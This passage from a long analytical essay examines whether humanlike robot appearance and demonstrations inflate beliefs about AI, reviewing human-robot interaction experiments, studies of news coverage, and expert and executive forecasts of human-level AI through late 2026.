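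If he is right, humanoids could also mislead people about AI. Someone might see a human shape and assume the robot has a human ability, such as understanding speech. They might then assume it has the other skills of a person who understands speech, and conclude that AI in general must be very advanced. Researchers have tested the step from shape to ability and the step from one skill to others, but the final step, to beliefs about AI, is mostly an inference.

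### From a human shape to a mind

In *FFAB*, Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) named the habit of judging a robot's abilities by its shape the "form function attribution bias". A more recent experiment suggests that a human shape only slightly affects how much of a mind people see in a robot.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot has a single arm with a gripper and scores 9.85 out of 100 in a database that rates how humanlike robots look. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 45.92. Nadine, a lifelike imitation of a woman, scores 96.95. Participants read that their robot did household chores autonomously. They then saw ten of its actions and wrote how they would expect the robot to explain each one.

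The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, want, feel or choose. "It saw creases in the fabric" counted, but an explanation that the robot's programming told it to separate light and dark clothes did not. Anthropomorphic explanations made up 64% of the total for Toyota's robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between a robot's human-likeness and the number of these explanations was 0.176, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives

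0.176² ≈ 0.03,

so the robot's looks accounted for only about 3% of the variation between participants.

Even this small effect is uncertain. Kopecka and Such made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, as is common in exploratory work. The effect's p-value was 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for just their three broadest comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017, which the result would narrowly miss.

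The 64% is more surprising than the differences between robots, because people expected even a one-armed machine to talk about what it knew or wanted. The instructions probably contributed, since a robot that restocks a fridge by itself must in some sense detect that the fridge is empty. Habits of speech may also have contributed. A driver can say that the satnav "thinks" the car is in a field without believing that the satnav has thoughts. Kopecka and Such suggest that people perceive a mind in the robot automatically but would be reluctant to say so if asked directly.

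Participants also chose three words to describe their robot. They used human descriptions, such as "friendly", most often for Nadine, but they also called it eerie more often than the others. Participants used "intelligent" or a synonym 12 times for Toyota's robot, 5 times for Nao and 9 times for Nadine, and "autonomous" or "independent" 12, 12 and 10 times, respectively. The words about intelligence and autonomy matter most for hype about AI, and people didn't use them more often for the more humanlike robots.

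A robot's movement may affect how intelligent it seems more than its shape does. *Beyond embodiment*, a 2025 conference abstract, compared efficient and inefficient movement in the humanoid robot Nao, a small wheeled vehicle and a rolling ball. Efficient movement raised ratings of intelligence and competence for all three, including the ball, which has no human shape.

An overall score for human-likeness may also hide the effects of particular features. Malle, Fischer and colleagues report in their research review, *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, that a torso, arms and fingers lead people to expect a robot to perceive, learn and communicate, while skin, eyelashes and clothes lead them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. By this account, Sophia's face would have suggested emotions more than competence, while Optimus,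 which has working hands but no face, could suggest competence more than emotions.

### What a robot can see and know

People often misjudge what a robot perceives and what it knows as a result. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke named this the perceptual belief problem. Kopecka and Such describe it as a mismatch between a robot's real perceptual and cognitive abilities and the ones people think it has.

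The problem arises because people predict each other's behaviour by keeping track of what others have seen. If a colleague was out of the room when somebody moved the milk, we expect them to look for it in the old place. This method works badly with a robot, whose eyes may be decorative. Passers-by in Turin waved at a Pepper robot in a shop window although its operators had switched off its cameras. People can also wrongly assume that a robot can't detect them, since one facing away may be tracking them with a laser scanner.

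A robot's software may not recognise what matters about an object, even when its camera is pointing at it. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that can tutor a child but cannot tell when the child is choking on a toy. A human tutor who could see the child would notice, so a parent might not think to ask whether the robot would. They also point out that a robot can follow a person's gaze with a simple algorithm. People take this as a sign that the robot understands what they are talking about, because a human listener who follows their gaze usually does.

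The robot's appearance may make this problem worse. In Kopecka and Such's experiment, people mentioned sensors or scanning more often for Toyota's robot than for Nao or Nadine. Someone who thinks of a robot as having a sensor may wonder what it detects, but someone who thinks it "sees" will probably assume it sees what they do. Kopecka and Such propose that robots could correct this assumption by explaining themselves in less human terms, but they did not test the idea.

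### From one skill to others

Engineers can develop each of a robot's skills separately, so a robot that has one skill may lack a related one. For example, it may ask "How are you?" and have no software for understanding the answer. Inferring one skill from another is more reasonable with people, since anyone who can discuss last night's basketball can almost certainly carry a plate. As Malle and colleagues put it, people find it hard to imagine a being with isolated abilities that don't build on each other.

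*Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) tested whether talking makes a robot seem better at physical work. The researchers made eight videos of a robot fetching a ready meal from a microwave while an actor washed dishes nearby. In half of them, the robot dropped the meal. Depending on the video, the robot asked the actor whether he had watched a basketball game, warned him that it was about to move backwards, did both, or stayed silent. Each of 186 Americans watched two videos online and rated each robot's ability to do 14 jobs, including laundry, gardening and childcare, on a scale from 1 to 7.

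Robots that talked scored 4.74 on average and silent ones 4.35, a difference of 0.39 points. Robots that fetched the meal successfully scored 5.30 and those that dropped it 4.04, a difference of 1.27. A few words of conversation or warning therefore raised ratings of the robot's ability at physical work about 30% as much as fetching the meal did. Talking didn't make the robot any better at laundry, so this is direct evidence that people infer one skill from another.

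Small talk raised the ratings more than warnings did when the robot succeeded, but less when it failed. Comments from participants suggest that a chatty robot seemed odd when it dropped a meal without noticing, whereas the warnings "revealed its limitations". This explanation is plausible, but the reversal may be due to chance, because the researchers found no significant interaction between success and type of speech.

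Cha and colleagues contrast the effect of speech on a robot's ratings with that of speed. In a separate study, they found that doubling a robot's speed had no significant effect, and concluded that people overlook some real improvements while imagining others. The contrast is uncertain because the faster robot averaged 4.00 and the slower one 3.66, a difference almost as large as the effect of speech. The speed study recruited only 20 people, too few to distinguish a difference of that size from none.

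A robot's shape may affect how far people generalise about its abilities. According to *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2020), a 2016 study by Kwon and colleagues found that people tend to generalise the social abilities of humanoids, which leads to very high expectations. A viewer would make this mistake if they saw Sophia answer a question and concluded that it could follow any conversation.

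### What a description or a video can change

People form expectations from what they hear about a robot as well as from its looks. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave people a description that set high or low expectations of a robot before they met it. The robot was either Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The description changed what people believed the robot could do, and those with low expectations were less disappointed afterwards and thought it more competent.

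The result suggests that honest captions on robot videos could help, because descriptions changed people's beliefs while the robot's appearance stayed the same. But the experiment had only 24 participants, or six for each combination of robot and description if the groups were equal, so one or two enthusiasts could noticeably change a group's average. Both robots were also shaped like animals, and expectations raised by a dinosaur may be easier to lower than those raised by a humanoid.

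Dennler, Ruan and colleagues point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset*, however, that people who expect too little of a robot will think it useless. A company that responded to Paepcke and Takayama's result by setting expectations as low as possible might therefore attract very few customers, even if those customers were satisfied.

In the first study in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people videos, two to three minutes long, of one of two robots. Pepper worked as a waiter, and Furhat, a stationary robot with a face projected onto it, asked restaurant customers for feedback. The robot did everything well in one version, but in the other it misheard people, behaved rudely and shut down halfway through.

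Viewers then rated how well the robot could perceive and interpret its surroundings, on a scale from 1 to 7. The median for Pepper was 3.71 after the good video and 2.71 after the bad one, and for Furhat it was 4.0 and 2.85. Lower ratings after the bad videos are unsurprising, because the robots performed worse in them. But even after watching a robot work without mistakes, viewers typically rated its perception at or slightly below the middle of the scale, so they were not very credulous.

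The videos also changed some attitudes to robots in general. After the good Pepper video, agreement that robots benefit society rose from 5.2 to 5.6 out of 7. After the bad one, personal unease about robots rose from 3.0 to 3.2. The good Furhat video raised unease as well as approval. These shifts are small, and the researchers measured them minutes after the video, so they may not last.

### From one robot to AI in general

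The closest these experiments come to showing an effect on beliefs about AI progress is a change in attitudes to all robots. *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) similarly cites earlier evidence that a robot's looks, name or movements can change what people expect of every robot. But someone can expect more of robots without changing their mind about AI that has no body.

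In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) asked 433 people (average age 29) about machine intelligence, what they thought robots could do, and which robots they had met, seen in the news or remembered from films. Only 11% had ever had contact with a social robot, while 52% had seen a report about one. On average, they remembered nine of the 25 fictional robots on a list that included the Terminator and Wall-E.

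In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people with more experience of robots, mostly through films and news reports, expected them to have more skills. Someone one standard deviation higher in experience was, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher in expected skills. Horstmann and Krämer write that media experience "leads to" high expectations, but a survey cannot establish this, because people who already expect more of robots may choose to watch more films about them. The expectations also weren't especially high, averaging 3.56 for machine-like skills and 1.56 for humanlike ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

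The survey also asked how many years it would take for robots to become more intelligent than humans. Of the participants, 43% said never, and the others gave an average of 63 years. This is probably the most relevant question in any of these studies, but the published analysis does not test whether people with more experience of robots expect them to surpass human intelligence sooner.

None of these experiments measured people's beliefs about AGI before and after they watched a robot video, and none compared viewers who knew about a remote operator with viewers who didn't, even though hidden operators are common in the field. Malle and colleagues worry that researchers who hide an operator from participants add to false beliefs about robots, especially if they don't explain properly afterwards.

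The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could show people the same shirt-folding video with and without a caption about the operator, and include a group that saw no robot. They would have to choose the question about AI carefully. In the 2019 survey, the standard deviation of the forecasts was 177 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. With 100 people in each of two groups, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the averages would be

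177 × √(2/100) ≈ 25 years.

If a video brought people's forecasts forward by ten years, the variation in their answers would hide the effect. Asking for the probability that AGI arrives by a particular date would be better, because answers can't exceed 100%.

There is also a reason to expect a small effect from shape alone. Suppose that beliefs pass along the chain in a simple way, so that the strengths of the links multiply. Take Kopecka and Such's 0.176 for the link from shape to ability, and a generous 0.5 for each of the other two. The overall effect would be

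0.176 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04,

which is close to nothing. This is only a rough illustration, because the studies measured different things and the two values of 0.5 are invented. Real demonstrations also combine a human shape with speech, skilled movement and a chief executive's forecasts, any of which could affect beliefs about AI directly.

People may also judge robots by what they know of AI. Ken Goldberg worried that people who have watched chatbots improve suddenly will expect the same of humanoids. In 2026 most people can judge an AI's conversation for themselves by using a chatbot, so they may rely less on robots as evidence about AI than they did in 2019. Or they may assume that every humanoid they see is as intelligent as a chatbot. These studies can't show which is more common.

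### Do the ratings predict what people think after real contact?

One objection is that participants lose nothing by rating a picture carelessly, so they have no reason to think hard about what a robot can do. They might also change their minds after five minutes with one.

Horstmann and Krämer's 2020 laboratory experiment supports this objection, because it brought people face to face with a robot. The 162 participants, nearly all students, first read that the robot, Nao, was highly skilled at interacting. Some read that it would become a helpful assistant, and others that it would take over human jobs. They then played a guessing game and exchanged personal details with Nao, which an experimenter secretly controlled from the next room. Nao conversed fairly naturally with half of the participants. With the others, it made grammatical mistakes, misunderstood answers and could handle only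 replies such as "yes" and "no".

On a scale from 1 to 5, the skilled robot scored 4.03 for competence and the clumsy one 3.38. Dividing this gap by the typical spread of the scores gives a standard measure of its size:

(4.03 − 3.38) / √((0.66² + 0.80²) / 2) ≈ 0.89.

This is a large effect. By the same calculation, the effect of the two descriptions was about 0.19, too small for the study to detect reliably, although participants did find the future competitor less sociable. How often participants had seen robots in films or in the news did not detectably affect their ratings.

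Horstmann and Krämer conclude that a robot's behaviour matters more than people's expectations. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't vary the most relevant expectation. All the participants had read that Nao was skilled, and the descriptions differed only in what it would do in the future. A group that expected a clumsy robot would have shown whether the low scores came from disappointment or from a bad conversation.

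The study also didn't measure the effect of telling participants that Nao had an operator. The researchers debriefed everyone only after collecting the ratings. They could have asked the same questions again after the debriefing to see how competent Nao still seemed.

A second video can also override the impression left by the first. In their main study, Yadollahi and colleagues showed 415 people the good or bad restaurant video and then one of the same robot failing in a museum. After both videos, people who had first seen Pepper succeed rated it no differently from those who had first seen it fail. But when Furhat explained its mistakes, people who had first seen it fail were more satisfied with the explanations, and rated the robot as more expressive, than people who had first seen it succeed.

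Outside the laboratory, the setting can change what people expect of the same machine. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*, interviewed people from ten organisations in Dubai that had used social robots. One organisation had sent a delivery robot to the Expo 2020 world fair, where visitors talked to it and assumed it would reply "just because it is a robot". Residents of a housing development, who had the robot for a year and a half, mostly treated it as a delivery service. This is one interviewee's recollection, and the residents also had a practical use for the robot, so their longer time with it may not fully explain the difference.

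Spending time with a robot doesn't always lower people's expectations. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* studied isolated students who kept a robot kitten at home. Some expected too much and were disappointed, while others expected an ordinary toy and were pleasantly surprised. The field studies of Pepper found a similar mix.

So ratings of pictures are a poor guide to what owners will think after a month, but hype about humanoids mostly reaches people who will never own one. Like the participants in these experiments, they see Optimus or IRON in a photograph or a short video, and no later contact corrects their impression. Beliefs about the future of AI matter only if they last, so for this audience the more serious weakness of the experiments is that they measured opinions within minutes.

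### How far Brooks's claim holds

Brooks is right that people infer a robot's abilities from superficial features. But the evidence for his other claim, that a more human shape makes a robot seem smarter, is weak, at least for still pictures. Kopecka and Such's participants were no more likely to call Nadine intelligent than a one-armed machine on wheels. People also seemed to expect conversation from a delivery robot at a world fair and parcels from the same robot in a housing development, so their expectations depend on the setting as well as the robot.

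The other part of the claim, that people won't accept a robot that doesn't keep its promise, has some support from Paepcke and Takayama's study of 24 participants. The clumsy Nao is weaker evidence, because people might have disliked it just as much without any promise. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether they would keep using the robot, which is what acceptance would mean for a company like Brooks's.

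Brooks's rule is still sensible advice for designers, who can choose a robot's shape more easily than they can control its publicity. They may be able to do even more by changing what the robot says. When Cha and colleagues' robot asked about basketball, viewers gave it credit for housework it couldn't do, whereas a plain warning that it was about to move backwards taught some viewers its limits. Several participants also found the warnings tiresome, which gives a company that wants people to enjoy its robot a reason to use small talk instead.

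## News coverage, robot demonstrations and forecasts of human-level AI

Most people know humanoids only from the news, and critics often complain that the news makes the public expect human-level AI too soon. That complaint combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether journalists favour company announcements by counting articles, and whether published forecasts are unusually early by comparing them with surveys of experts. Showing that the news changes people's beliefs requires an experiment or a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. Nobody can be sure that people expect human-level AI too soon until the date they expect has passed.

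### How much of the news comes from companies

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study from December 2018, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on the industry's new products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of journalists' sources, almost twice as many as universities did, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

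An article about a product launch can still be critical, so these figures don't measure hype. But the researchers also found that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. In a companion analysis, they argued that the coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve almost any problem. This was their interpretation of the articles, and they did not test what readers concluded. In *Freezing Out* (2023), Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge reached a similar view of Canada's established news media, which they thought had kept AI from becoming publicly controversial.

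Both studies are about AI in general. The largest comparison for robots is *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019). It covers about 17,000 news items and 1,900 pitches on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, mostly from 2011 to 2018, and 38,000 tweets. Software looked up each word in lists of positive and negative words, added up the scores and grouped similar texts. An average of 28% of the news items fell into positive groups, compared with 42% of the tweets and at least 62% of the Kickstarter pitches. About three-quarters of the news was neutral. Only Twitter had a negative group, which contained 10% of the tweets and was mostly about sex robots.

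In this study, journalists were less enthusiastic about robots than people on Twitter, and much less so than people trying to sell robots. This counts against the idea that the press is the main source of excitement. However, the tweets date from around mid-2018, so the study can't show whether news or public opinion changed first. Many of the neutral tweets were advertisements, which are poor evidence of public opinion.

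A bigger problem is that the method measures tone. "Robots will match humans this year" is a very strong forecast, but it might well count as neutral because it contains no obviously emotional words. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a tweet containing "this happy robot helps kids with autism", which scores as positive but makes no forecast.

Two robot stories from 2026 show how a company's view can enter the news without any error by the journalist. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) opens with a wheeled robot that heats fried chicken and serves breakfast in under eight minutes. The robot was in a model apartment in Wuhan. Its developer, GigaAI, had put a first batch of 100 robots into household testing, so the headline was accurate, but readers could easily have thought the breakfast was served in somebody's home. The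 Reuters journalist Frandino (2026) covered a San Francisco cleaning service under the headline *Can a humanoid robot clean your house? A San Francisco company says yes*.

Other headlines were openly sceptical. *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics* (Goldman, 2026) followed the chief executive's announcement that a breakthrough in robotics was nearly here with "But is it?" A handful of stories can't show which attitude is more common. A new count like the 2018 study would be more useful, especially if it recorded whether each article stated who or what was controlling the robot.

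Relying on company sources doesn't necessarily lead to forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) compares the views of four people who lead or founded AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI was about to rival human intelligence or already surpassing it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to found AMI Labs, thought the usual approach would never get there.

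### Which forecasts get into print

In a 2012 study that cites the Life article about Shakey, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed.

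That is a good reason to distrust any single date, but it doesn't show whether published forecasts give earlier dates than most researchers believe, because the collection contains only public forecasts. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, compared public statements with surveys. It concluded that public statements were probably more optimistic, but that the typical difference was less than ten years.

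A difference like this can arise even if everyone is honest, for example if researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to write about it and to find a journalist who wants to quote them.

| Expected wait for AGI | Researchers | Chance of getting into print | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 years | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| 60 years | 20 | 5% | 1 |

The 100 researchers expect to wait 32 years on average, whereas the 17 published forecasts average

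(10 × 10 + 6 × 30 + 1 × 60) / 17 = 20 years.

The median drops even further, from 30 years to 10, even though nobody in the example has exaggerated or changed their mind. AI Impacts found a smaller difference, so the real filter is probably weaker.

Some of the filtering happens before journalists are involved. AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Those working on AGI may know more about it, but people who think it is a century away also have little reason to make it their career.

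Forecasts can also lose their qualifications as they spread. In January 2026, Huang gave a very early date for human-level robots, then explained at some length why robot hands were difficult. Nine months later, *Media Monitor* listed the forecast among the industry's bold predictions but left out the explanation. People also quote the 1970 Life article without the doubts it reported.

Journalists like bold denials that human-level AI is coming, too. "Never" makes a better quotation than "probably in the 2040s", so the news may leave out people with moderate views and wide uncertainty. Readers would then see a sharper disagreement than exists among researchers, and it is hard to predict whether that would make their own forecasts earlier or later.

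### Whether coverage changes what people expect

In his November 2026 essay *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks writes that heavy hype leads people to think a technology has changed the world forever and will keep changing it in unimaginable ways. He has watched several waves of enthusiasm for AI and may well be right, but he offers this as an observation, without measurements. Goertzel's claim that half the public thought AGI had already arrived was not based on a survey either.

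The best experimental evidence on news coverage concerns AI's risks. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 people were randomly assigned to read headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. People who read about catastrophes became more concerned about them and remained just as concerned about present harms. Because the assignment was random, the results show that a few headlines can change beliefs about AI's future, at least briefly. But the experiments didn't measure beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive, and the headlines were about AI in general rather than robots.

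No published experiment or panel survey seems to isolate the effect of robot coverage on forecasts of AGI. Horstmann and Krämer's survey can't show whether the exposure to robots or the high expectations came first.

A panel survey could help separate the two by questioning the same people before and after a big televised show, such as China's New Year gala. Suppose 40% of future viewers and 40% of non-viewers expect AGI within ten years, and a month later the figures are 46% and 44%. Expectations rose among people who never saw the robots, perhaps because of a new chatbot, so the most that the show could explain is

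(46 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 2 percentage points.

If only viewers had been surveyed, all six points would have seemed to come from the robots. Even the two points might not be due to the robots, since people who watch the gala may also follow other technology news.

### What the public and researchers expect

The public seems to have expected human-level AI earlier than researchers did. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that within ten years machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically important tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, who answered a similar but stricter question. Their combined forecast reached 50% only after 45 years.

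These results are much weaker evidence that hype badly misled the public than they might have seemed in 2019, because researchers' forecasts have since moved towards the public's and the ten years don't run out until 2028. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey they had run only a year before.

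Forecasts depend at least as much on how the question is worded as on who answers it. For the survey's main question, researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their 50% date was 2047. Others in the same survey were asked the same about every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. A newspaper could accurately report either "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" or "AI researchers think full automation is almost a century away".

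Both questions also include physical work, so a machine that could prove theorems but couldn't fit a kitchen would not count. People who run AI laboratories usually use a narrower definition. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. In January 2026 he put it five to ten years away, and by October he expected it in two to three, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, forecasts "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of this before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

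| Forecaster | What has to happen | Includes physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2018 | Machines beat the typical person at almost all economically important tasks | Yes | 54% by 2028 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 50% by 2116 |
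| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | No | Two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the mental work people typically can | No | 65% before 2028 |

The researchers' forecasts differ from Legg's partly because they predate three years of very fast progress. Robots account for another part of the difference, since someone could accept Legg's forecast and still expect to wait decades for machines that can do every physical job. Not everyone accepts the earlier dates, either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

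### Huang and LeCun in January 2026

At CES 2026, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, Huang made a widely quoted forecast about humanoid robots. Asked on 6 January how long they would take to match human-level ability, he replied "This year," according to TechSpot (2026). The day before, Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that this moment "is here" and that driverless taxis would be among the first to benefit. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes a humanoid at the show twitching through a preprogrammed wave for a crowd with phone cameras.

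He then said fine motor skills were extremely hard because hands and motors are hard to build and robots need touch as well as sight. He expected walking and whole-body movement to improve first, then grasping, and delicate handwork last. It is therefore unclear what he meant by "this year". He may have meant only that robots would move as well as people, but the question was about human-level ability in general, and journalists reported his answer that way.

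Huang had a commercial reason to be optimistic. Nvidia sells the chips that many robots use, and that week it was promoting Cosmos, a system for training robots in simulated worlds. He had been more cautious in March 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* reported that he expected humanoids to be widely used in factories in less than five years. The deadline for that forecast is still more than three years away.

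LeCun spoke at Davos about two weeks after CES. He doesn't seem to have been replying to Huang, though people often contrast their remarks, as *Media Monitor* does. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an unofficial summary of the talk, quotes him as saying that humanoids' impressive feats are "all precomputed" and that none of the companies "has any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful".

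LeCun argued that a robot has to predict the consequences of an action to plan it, and that models that generate text or images are bad at this in the physical world. If a camera pans across a room and stops halfway, no model can predict the faces of the people the camera hasn't reached. A model that predicts every pixel therefore uses computation on details nobody could know. LeCun wants models to predict a simplified description instead, for example that the room continues and has more people in it. He reported that one model of this type, V-JEPA 2, made much larger prediction errors when a video showed something impossible, such as a ball stopping in mid-air, which he took as a sign of some common sense.

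LeCun also had a commercial interest in the argument, because his new company is developing such models. His interviewer, the computer vision researcher Marc Pollefeys, disagreed with part of it and thought pixel prediction could work for narrow jobs where the robot knows the starting positions.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Huang's forecast looks wrong on any ordinary reading. Robots now run faster than people, but Figure's robots still failed at nearly half of their chores in unfamiliar homes. Huang's explanation has proved much more accurate than his date, because movement did improve first and handwork is still the weakest skill.

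LeCun was closer to the truth about the year, though he went too far in saying that "absolutely none" of the companies had any idea. "Precomputed" fairly describes a choreographed dance, but not a robot picking up toys it has never seen in a house it has never entered. He suggested a stricter test, which is whether a robot can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher without having done it before, as a ten-year-old can. Figure's robots had practised their chores elsewhere, so their results don't meet that test.

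One challenge to LeCun came from a university project in September. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a model that handles images and language, to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra had a store of remembered views of the room and a library of ready-made skills, including walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. It chose each skill and changed its plan when one failed. In an unfamiliar kitchen, with no training data from it, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad.

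Two months earlier, LeCun had called language models "completely useless, essentially" for handling real signals such as video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). The project suggests he was wrong, at least about using them to decide what to do next. LeCun could fairly reply that the model relied on movement skills that came from elsewhere. The demonstration also covers only two tasks, and a success rate across many kitchens would be more persuasive.

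### Laundry, running and theorems

In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when machines would acquire particular skills, and the answers are now a rough check on how well experts can predict the order in which machines acquire them. Each forecast below is the median estimate of the time until there is a 50% chance that machines have the skill.

| Skill | Forecast in 2016 | Position in early December 2026 |
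|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | About 6 years | Apparently not achieved |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | About 12 years | Probably achieved in April 2026 |
| Find and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | About 43 years | Largely achieved |

The running forecast was very good. Honor's robot averaged 25.1 km/h in the Beijing half-marathon, faster than the human 5 km record pace of about 24 km/h, and over about four times the distance.

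The survey's other two milestones came in the opposite order from the one forecast. Laundry folding was expected around 2022, but in September 2026 one of Figure's robots still took more than five minutes to fold four towels. The mathematics milestone was expected in about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Strictly, the survey required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and people had posed both of these. Even so, the forecast was off by roughly three decades.

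Anyone who judged AI progress by how well robots did laundry would have been badly misled. In 2022 they would have concluded that AI was behind schedule, and they might have pushed back their forecast of when AI would be able to do mathematics even further.

One reason for the split is that software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a model can try an enormous number of ideas and learn from the ones that work. A robot has to practice in real time, and a person has to reset the towels between attempts. Robots can also practice in simulation, but that helps much less with handling cloth than with running.

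Another reason is that hands are difficult to build. Newman notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and can bend in roughly two dozen ways. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Even a model that reasoned brilliantly would be limited by this hardware.

Robot demonstrations can also lead people to overestimate AI progress. The public mostly sees agility, but Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics. The robots' performance at the 2026 gala was therefore no reason to think that AI was close to human level.

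LeCun thinks fluent language misleads people in much the same way. "They fool us into thinking they are smart," he said of language models in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A model's skill with words doesn't show that it could load a dishwasher. But the proofs can't be dismissed as merely fluent, because software has checked them, and a proof that only sounded convincing would have failed.

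### What slow robots imply about AGI

How much the disappointing robots should lower someone's estimate of early AGI depends on what they mean by AGI. Take a person who thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and then learns that robots still struggle with housework in late 2026. If AGI means mental work, slow robots are nearly as likely in a world where it arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't. Say the chances are 80% and 90%. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

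0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly a change. If AGI must also do physical jobs, slow robots in 2026 would be much more surprising in a world that is four years from having it. With 30% in place of 80%, the estimate falls to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

These probabilities are illustrative. Someone who agrees with LeCun that real intelligence requires understanding the physical world would choose lower ones for mental work too. But LeCun would then have to explain how systems without that understanding proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His best answer is probably that mathematics, like language, consists of symbols. That may be right, but much economically and scientifically important work also consists of symbols.

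Robots could also catch up faster than their record suggests. Newman says many people in San Francisco's AI community believe that AI will take over intellectual work first and that humanoids will take over physical work soon after. He is sceptical and lists more than a dozen obstacles. But many of these are research problems, which AI that is good at research might help solve. Factories would still have to make robot hands and test whether they last.

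A failed robot forecast is better evidence about the forecaster than about AI. Musk's missed dates for Optimus are a good reason to discount his next one, and Huang's "this year" forecast should make people cautious about his other announcements. In September 2026, Huang declared for the second time that year that AGI had arrived. TechSpot covered the announcement wearily in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

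Legg was already giving roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in 2011, years before Sophia or Optimus existed. He based his forecast largely on the growth of computing power and not at all on robot demonstrations, so the failures of those demonstrations are no reason to dismiss it. He could still be wrong, and he works for a company that benefits from interest in AGI.

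## What developers gain from exaggeration, and how the cases differ

Ben Goertzel said that the publicity around Sophia, including the misunderstandings, helped his company attract funding. Other developers have been less frank, so the best evidence of what they gained is their fundraising, sales and share prices. The last column of the table gives the conclusion about AI that a trusting audience member might have drawn.

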